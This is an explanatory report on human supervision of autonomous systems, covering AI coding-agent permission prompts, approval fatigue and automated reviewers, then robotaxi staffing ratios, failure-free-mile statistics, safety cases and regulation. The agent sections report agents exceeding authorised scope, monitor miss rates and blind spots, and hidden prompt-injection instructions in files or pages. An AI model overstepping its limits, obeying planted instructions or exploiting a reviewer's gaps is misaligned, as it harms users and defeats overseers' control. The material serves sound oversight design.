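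Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. His comparison with METR's hours is inexact because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the models improve. Still, a designer who used the 50% horizon to decide how long an agent can work unchecked would be far too optimistic. Marcus makes the same objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50% bar does not measure reliable performance.

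An agent that fails one time in five can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours, and checking the agent's result takes half an hour. If the person redoes every failure, they spend an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours per task. This works only if the check finds the failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

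### Three ways to review an agent's actions

#### Approving every action

A *permission prompt* lets the user allow or refuse an action before it runs. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users have stopped reading the prompts.

Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replace one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This *approval fatigue* resembles the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured with his pointer.

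The earlier comparison of approval and veto assumed that a supervisor recognises 90% of wrong proposals, so approval would let through 2 of the 20 wrong actions in a thousand proposals. If the supervisor recognises only 13.6%, approval lets through 17, which is hardly better than reporting actions afterwards.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a careful programmer would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this, since having fewer prompts makes its product more attractive. But its users do push back on larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

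#### Approving risky actions only

The designer can reserve prompts for actions that could do serious harm. Claude Code's automated review, for example, skips file reads and searches, because they change nothing, and edits inside the project, because version control can reverse them. It checks shell commands, web access and changes outside the project.

This leaves people with fewer questions and more time for each, but the protection depends on sorting the actions correctly. None of Anthropic's studies gives an error rate for people who see only the risky actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which many risky changes were not checked because they were file edits inside the project.

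Users also sort commands badly when they do it themselves. By June 2026, half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules cover programs that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### Automated review

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second language model reviews the riskier actions. It works in two stages:

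1. A fast filter answers yes or no and blocks anything doubtful.
2. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the action at length and may allow it after all.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user to decide. If no user is present, it ends the process.

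The second stage trades some safety for fewer interruptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

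| Method | Dangerous commands missed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 86% in the planted test | Attention falls with each prompt |
| A person approves risky actions | No published figure | Depends on how well the rules sort actions |
| Automated review | 11% in the same test; 17% of the 52 real cases | Misjudges what the user has agreed to |

In the planted test, automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that automated review had allowed. Adding human review of every command would therefore have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. People's time is better spent reviewing plans and the few actions that nobody can undo.

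Results from real use also favor automated review, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% under automated review. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have had different tasks.

Deliberate attacks are harder to catch. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. The reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automated review, but on average only 0.09% succeeded without review, so most of that result comes from the models' own resistance to the attacks.

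Automated review also changes how many agents a person can supervise. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. In the earlier example, the time between interruptions would rise from 30 seconds to 270, and the fan-out from 4 to 28. That fan-out accounts only for the time spent on prompts, not the time needed to check the results from 28 agents.

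Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important production systems themselves. It describes automated review as a clear improvement for users who had switched off the checks, but arguably worse for those who read every prompt carefully.

### Why a written limit needs enforcement

In 2026, agents in tests acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, as Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts. Developers paused some of their work that year, according to Help Net Security. A designer therefore cannot rely on an agent to stay within a limit just because its instructions include one.

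Many limits on software agents exist only as instructions. Users of Claude Code can write rules for the agent in a text file, which the model reads along with its task. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in such files with the controls built into the product. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Human reviewers confirmed only about a third of the matches they checked, so the true share is probably much lower.

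Some rules have no match because they depend on meaning. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it cannot tell whether a file contains a password, so it cannot enforce "never commit secrets". Designers can often restate such a rule as a limit on what the agent's account is able to do:

| Written instruction | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| Do not change the live database | The account can only read it |
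| Do not send data outside the company | The network blocks every address not on a list |
| Do not publish code without review | The server refuses code that a second person has not approved |
| Do not commit secrets | The secrets are not on the machine where the agent works |
| Do not change your own permissions | The agent's account cannot write to the settings file |

These limits work like a robot's constraint boundary, and they hold however persuasive the agent's reasons are. An account without permission to delete a database fails every time it tries, whereas automated review can miss 17% of dangerous actions. Automated review is more useful when nobody can turn a rule into such a limit, as when deciding whether "clean up the old files" includes a colleague's files. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* therefore recommends using auto mode's automated review inside an isolated environment.

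Enforced limits can contain mistakes too. An account may have inherited a permission that everyone has forgotten, or there may be a second route to a database the limit was meant to block. Before an agent starts work, someone should log in with its account, attempt each forbidden action on a harmless copy of the system, and check that every attempt fails. They should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, because each tool can provide another way around the limits.

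## Gathering the evidence and permission to reduce supervision

A company that has set its limits, tested its fallbacks and measured its queue will eventually want fewer supervisors per vehicle. It then has to show that the system will stay safe with less human help, and in many places it also needs a permit.

### Withdrawing the human in stages

California already regulates driverless vehicles in stages. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* explains that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. These stages cover whether a safety driver sits in the car. A company also has to plan the move from a remote supervisor who watches one car to one who answers requests from many.

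| Stage | Enter when | Stop when | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human on board | The car has passed track tests, including tests with the link cut | The human has to prevent a crash that the runtime monitor should have prevented | Track and simulator |
| Human watching one car remotely | Over a set mileage, no human on board had to act to prevent harm, and the fallbacks work in an empty car | The car stops somewhere dangerous, or the supervisor has to stop it to prevent harm | Humans return to the cars on that route |
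| Human answering requests from many cars | Supervisors have almost never had to help a car that had not asked | Too many answers miss their deadline, or a car fails without asking | Fewer active cars the same day, then one supervisor per car |

When supervisors go from watching one car each to only answering requests, they can no longer catch mistakes that a car makes without requesting help. Suppose supervisors watching cars make 50 useful interventions in 10,000 hours, 48 after a request and 2 without one. In the next stage, supervisors can still make the 48, with some delay, but nobody will make the other 2, so the company has to fix their causes first. Engineers can judge which interventions were useful by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator without the human's action, although simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

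Managers should write the stopping rule before the stage begins, because afterwards they will have reasons to explain away a bad week. The rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles a week and the company accepts an average of one minor failure, such as a blocked driveway, over that distance. If the company stops the fleet after any minor failure, it will stop a fleet that fails at exactly the accepted rate in 63% of weeks. If it waits for four failures in a week, it will stop that fleet in only 2% of weeks, but will still stop one that fails five times as often in 73%. The company should stop the fleet after a single failure that could kill someone, because an unnecessary pause does far less harm than a death.

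An operator that reduces supervision needs a practical way to restore it. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted driverless operation everywhere. It returned to the road in Phoenix about six months later with people driving the cars. Pulling over was the robotaxi's fallback, and it caused part of the harm, so tests before a car runs empty should include pulling over after a collision.

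Regulators can now order more limited cutbacks. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department may restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it. Reducing the fleet is also a company's quickest remedy, because it can park half its cars in an evening but can't hire and train twice as many supervisors that quickly.

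### What failure-free miles can prove

Each stage depends on a record without serious failures, and a simple formula gives the most that such a record can show. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, p ≈ 3 / n

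A system with a failure rate above 3 / n has less than a 5% chance of completing n trials without a failure. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to American roads, where people were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover them. More frequent events need much less driving:

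| To match human drivers on | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

If one death occurs, the first figure rises to about 435 million miles, because the bound after one failure is 4.74 / n. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

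California requires far fewer miles. Manufacturers must complete 50,000 at each testing phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. If a car drove its 50,000 miles without a failure, the 3/n rule would show only that it fails less than once every 16,700 miles. Even 500,000 failure-free miles by a truck would fall short of the 1.6 million needed to show that it matches human drivers on reported crashes. Meeting the mileage requirement therefore can't show that a system is good, though the requirement can screen out bad ones. That may be why California also requires a safety case at each phase, as FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports.

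The 3/n rule also holds only if the system stays the same and the test miles resemble the miles to come. A company that updates its software every few weeks has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its injury crashes directly with those of human drivers. It reported that by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same places.

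An earlier comparison used insurance claims instead of crash reports. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that the cars led to 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury in 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 78 and 26 over the same distance. With only two injury claims, the size of the reduction in injuries claimed is uncertain, but even the low end of the estimated range is roughly 70%.

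One objection to both comparisons is that the company that sells the rides helped produce them. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, so researchers who use police data have to estimate the missing ones, and a high estimate makes the robotaxi look better. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The Swiss Re comparison partly answers this last objection, because injury claims were still about 90% lower than for recent cars with driver-assistance features.

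The figures cannot yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because human drivers would have had only one or two deaths in 127 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Crash counts also leave out some harms, such as when a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco power cut.

Still, the choice of comparison alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The difference is good evidence that Waymo's cars, on the roads where they drive and with the remote staff they had, injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it is weak evidence about other companies' cars.

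### Why the record does not cover fewer supervisors

A crash record shows how safely the cars drove with the help they had from people. If the company halves the number of people helping, it has a different system, and the miles driven before the change are only indirect evidence of the new system's safety.

Take a small centre with 10 supervisors and 200 cars, or 20 cars each. Each car sends one request an hour, an answer takes a minute on average, and a car gives up and starts its fallback if nobody has begun to answer within 30 seconds. The company then adds another 200 cars without hiring anyone. The Erlang C formula gives:

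| | 20 cars per supervisor | 40 cars per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Time each supervisor is busy | 33% | 67% |
| Requests that have to wait | 0.25% | 17% |
| Requests still waiting after 30 seconds | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Fallbacks for lack of an answer | One every 56 hours | 13 an hour |

The supervisors are still below the 70% workload at which Cummings and Guerlain expect performance to suffer, so looking only at workload would reveal no problem. But the cars now use their fallback hundreds of times as often. If one fallback in a thousand stops a car somewhere dangerous, this would happen about once in six years at the old centre and once every three days at the new one. A company could drive 100 million miles at the old ratio without learning whether its fallback is good enough for the new ratio.

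Average mileage also contains few correlated failures. Suppose a power cut affects half the cars, and each affected car needs a one-minute confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving. At any moment, about 17 of the 100 affected cars would be standing still under the old centre, compared with about 133 of 200 under the new one.

For events like this, n in the 3/n rule is the number of power cuts, not the number of miles. A fleet that has handled ten power cuts without trouble could still fail in as many as a quarter of future ones. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 power cuts without a failure. No company can wait for that many regional power cuts, so most of the evidence has to come from drills and simulation.

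### The intervention rates that companies keep private

Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff help the cars. The Office of Senator Markey argues that this figure is relevant to how autonomous the cars are, and finds Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely.

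Companies usually defend withholding the rate on grounds of trade secrecy, which Waymo also claimed when California's regulators first asked how many of its cars had stalled in the power cut. A rival could use the rate to estimate a company's labour costs, and a raw count doesn't distinguish a precautionary confirmation from a rescue. These are valid reasons to give the figure confidentially to a regulator, or to publish it by type of request, but not to withhold it altogether.

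In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that the cars were in remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. That figure alone implies that one person could have handled at most 25 to 50 cars, even if requests never overlapped and the person took no breaks.

Cummings and Mitchell's simulations showed how much a supervisor's capacity falls when vehicles have to wait for attention. Unless outsiders know how often cars request help and how long they wait, they can't tell whether a ratio of 40 cars per supervisor leaves plenty of spare capacity or none.

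California is changing the data it collects on self-driving cars. For years it required companies to report *disengagements*, the moments when a test car's automatic driving switched off. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that commenters wanted reports of system failures instead, to avoid large numbers of reports about routine switch-offs. The new rules also cover immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These reports should give a better picture of the cars, but may never include a car that asks for help 20 times a day and always gets it in time.

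### A safety case for 40 vehicles per supervisor

No single number can justify reducing supervision, so engineers use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The argument splits one main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reader can then see which claim each piece of evidence supports, and what would follow if that evidence were wrong.

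For the centre with 10 supervisors, the top claim might be that 400 cars will cause no more harm per mile than 200 cars do now, on the same roads. It could rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A car stays safe without an answer | Tests with the link cut at the worst places, and a record of where each car stopped | A stretch of road where cars stop in a live lane |
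| Answers arrive in time | Request rates and answer times for the busiest hours | More than 1% of requests wait longer than 30 seconds |
| Supervisors still notice wrong plans | Planted errors at the new workload, including late in a shift | Supervisors miss clearly more of them than before |
| Cars ask when they need to | Random reviews of decisions the cars made alone | Harmful errors that no request preceded |
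| A city-wide failure does not block the streets | A drill in which the company removes cars from service automatically | The queue keeps growing after the cut |
| The company can go back | Timed trials of parking half the fleet | Parking them takes longer than the backlog takes to become serious |

This case fails at the second claim because, with the figures above, about 3.3% of requests wait too long. The company could hire two more supervisors, which would cut that share to 0.3% and leave each supervisor with about 33 cars. Or it could improve the cars until they send half as many requests, which would restore the old workload. It could test either plan by adding the new cars while extra supervisors stand by, and withdraw the extra supervisors only after the claims have held through a busy season.

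A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. A review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long record had to be safe. A company with 100 million good miles faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe. The last column of the table partly protects against this, because it commits the company in advance to what evidence would change its mind, but an independent reviewer paid to find such evidence is better protection.

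### What the rules ask of the human

Laws on autonomous systems could regulate the human's part by fixing a ratio of people to machines, a response time, a level of competence, or only an outcome such as safe operation. The main ones differ widely in how binding they are:

| Rule | What it fixes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's proposed Part 108 for drones | Outcome, with training | Proposed; final rule under review |
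| California DMV rules for driverless vehicles | Response times and competence | Adopted in April 2026; some parts phased in |
| California's SB 1246 | Communication capacity, competence and later a response time on site | Enacted; operative from July 2028 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Outcome, with licensed operators | Law, but most detailed rules still to come |
| UN Regulation No. 157 for Level 3 cars | Response time | In force since 2021 |
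| UN's new regulation on automated driving | Outcome, shown by a safety case | Not yet in force |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Responsibility, competence and a means to intervene | Not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Outcome, with competent overseers | Law, but high-risk duties apply only from December 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Outcome, with training and senior review | Internal policy; current version from 2023 |

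None of them fixes a ratio of machines to supervisors.

#### Drones

In August 2025 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A company would appoint flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that no coordinator could oversee more aircraft than they can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal conditions.

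The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* adds that coordinators would not need a pilot certificate and that the agency would judge case by case any plans to fly several drones at once. Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the company and its operations supervisor. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, but on 3 December it was still under the White House review that had begun on 10 July, according to AVweb.

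#### Road vehicles

California's rules of April 2026 require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They also set separate standards for people who drive remotely and people who only assist. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* reports that the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July. A dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, as one did during the power cut, would now have a clear violation to report. The Teamsters union is suing over the part that lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, not over the response times (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*).

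Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires a self-driving car to drive as safely as a careful and competent human. When nobody on board is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator will have to detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The government has aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take control, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed, it travels 361 metres in that time. The UN's newer regulation also covers cars without a driver, and relies on a safety case and an audit of the company's safety management. An expert group approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote in June. UN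 vehicle regulations take at least six months to enter into force after a vote, so this one could not take effect before 2027. Like China's new standard on handling failures locally, these rules require the car to handle the situation itself when nobody answers.

#### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drafted a code for ships that sail with few or no crew. Every ship must still have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. The first version is voluntary, and the IMO plans for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032. The interval leaves time to learn from the first ships, but until the mandatory version takes effect, each country decides what to require.

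#### High-risk AI and weapons

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The article sets a fixed number of people only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not apply to military systems, and it does not directly govern robotaxis because the Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft and ships mostly to their own safety laws.

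US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. Depending on the weapon and the situation, commanders and operators may exercise this judgement by choosing the area, time and kind of target beforehand. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or seek further input from its operator.

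The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise. A ship's missile defence, like the car braking for a pedestrian, may have only seconds to react. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

### Fixed ratios or performance requirements

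California came close to fixing a ratio of remote staff to driverless vehicles. State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, at first required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three driverless passenger vehicles. The California Legislature's *SB 1246* analysis shows that an amendment changed this to one for every five. By July 2026, the bill instead required staff to be able to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

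The version that became law on 30 September has no ratio, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Companies will need enough communication capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that run at once, but the capacity requirement does not ensure that enough people are available to answer. Companies must also send technicians to incidents immediately, and the DMV must set reasonable arrival times by July 2028. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that companies face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

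Cortese argued that remote operators are responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time and that firefighters cannot wait for understaffed companies. One advantage of a required staffing ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and cars, without the intervention rates that companies keep private. It also keeps more staff on duty than an ordinary day requires, so more are available in an emergency. In the earlier power-cut example, the company needed about 110 agents for 3,000 cars but had 70. Even the weaker ratio of one to five would have put 600 on duty. A ratio would also prevent companies from undercutting careful competitors by running with fewer staff.

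Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objects that the bill's single staffing ratio would cover both remote drivers and assistants, whose jobs differ greatly, and would ignore measures of performance such as requests per hour, trip or mile. A company that halved its cars' need for help would still have to employ as many people. With one agent required for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 agents, who would be idle 95% of the time if requests kept only 50 of them busy. Long idle periods also make it harder for agents to stay attentive.

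The same ratio can also give different service at centres of different sizes. The centre with 10 supervisors and 400 cars left 3.3% of requests waiting for more than 30 seconds. One with 20 supervisors and 800 cars has the same ratio, but its larger shared queue cuts this to 0.2%.

Performance requirements are better in principle, but they only work if they are precise and someone can check them. "Immediately respond to all calls" is not precise enough, because no centre with a finite staff can always meet it. An earlier draft of SB 1246 came closer by requiring technicians to reach an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time, but a company could still comply if all its failures fell on the night of a power cut. A usable rule for remote staff would specify what share of requests they must answer, how quickly and under what conditions. For example, it could require them to answer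 99% of requests within 30 seconds, both in ordinary traffic and in an annual drill in which half the fleet requests help at once.

The case against ratios also has a weakness, which is a lack of data. Reason Foundation wants regulators to look at requests per hour, trip or mile, but all seven companies declined to give Markey those figures. SB 1246 will require quarterly data on immobilised cars, crashes and technicians' response times, but the summary of the law does not list the cars' own requests for help.

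A regulator could start every company at a low ratio of cars to supervisors and let it raise that ratio by submitting its request rates, its answer times in the busiest hours and the results of a drill. Companies with good figures would then benefit from disclosing them, while companies that withheld their figures would have to employ more supervisors per car. California's DMV may already have a tool for part of this, since it can limit a company's fleet size, but only when it finds that public safety requires it.
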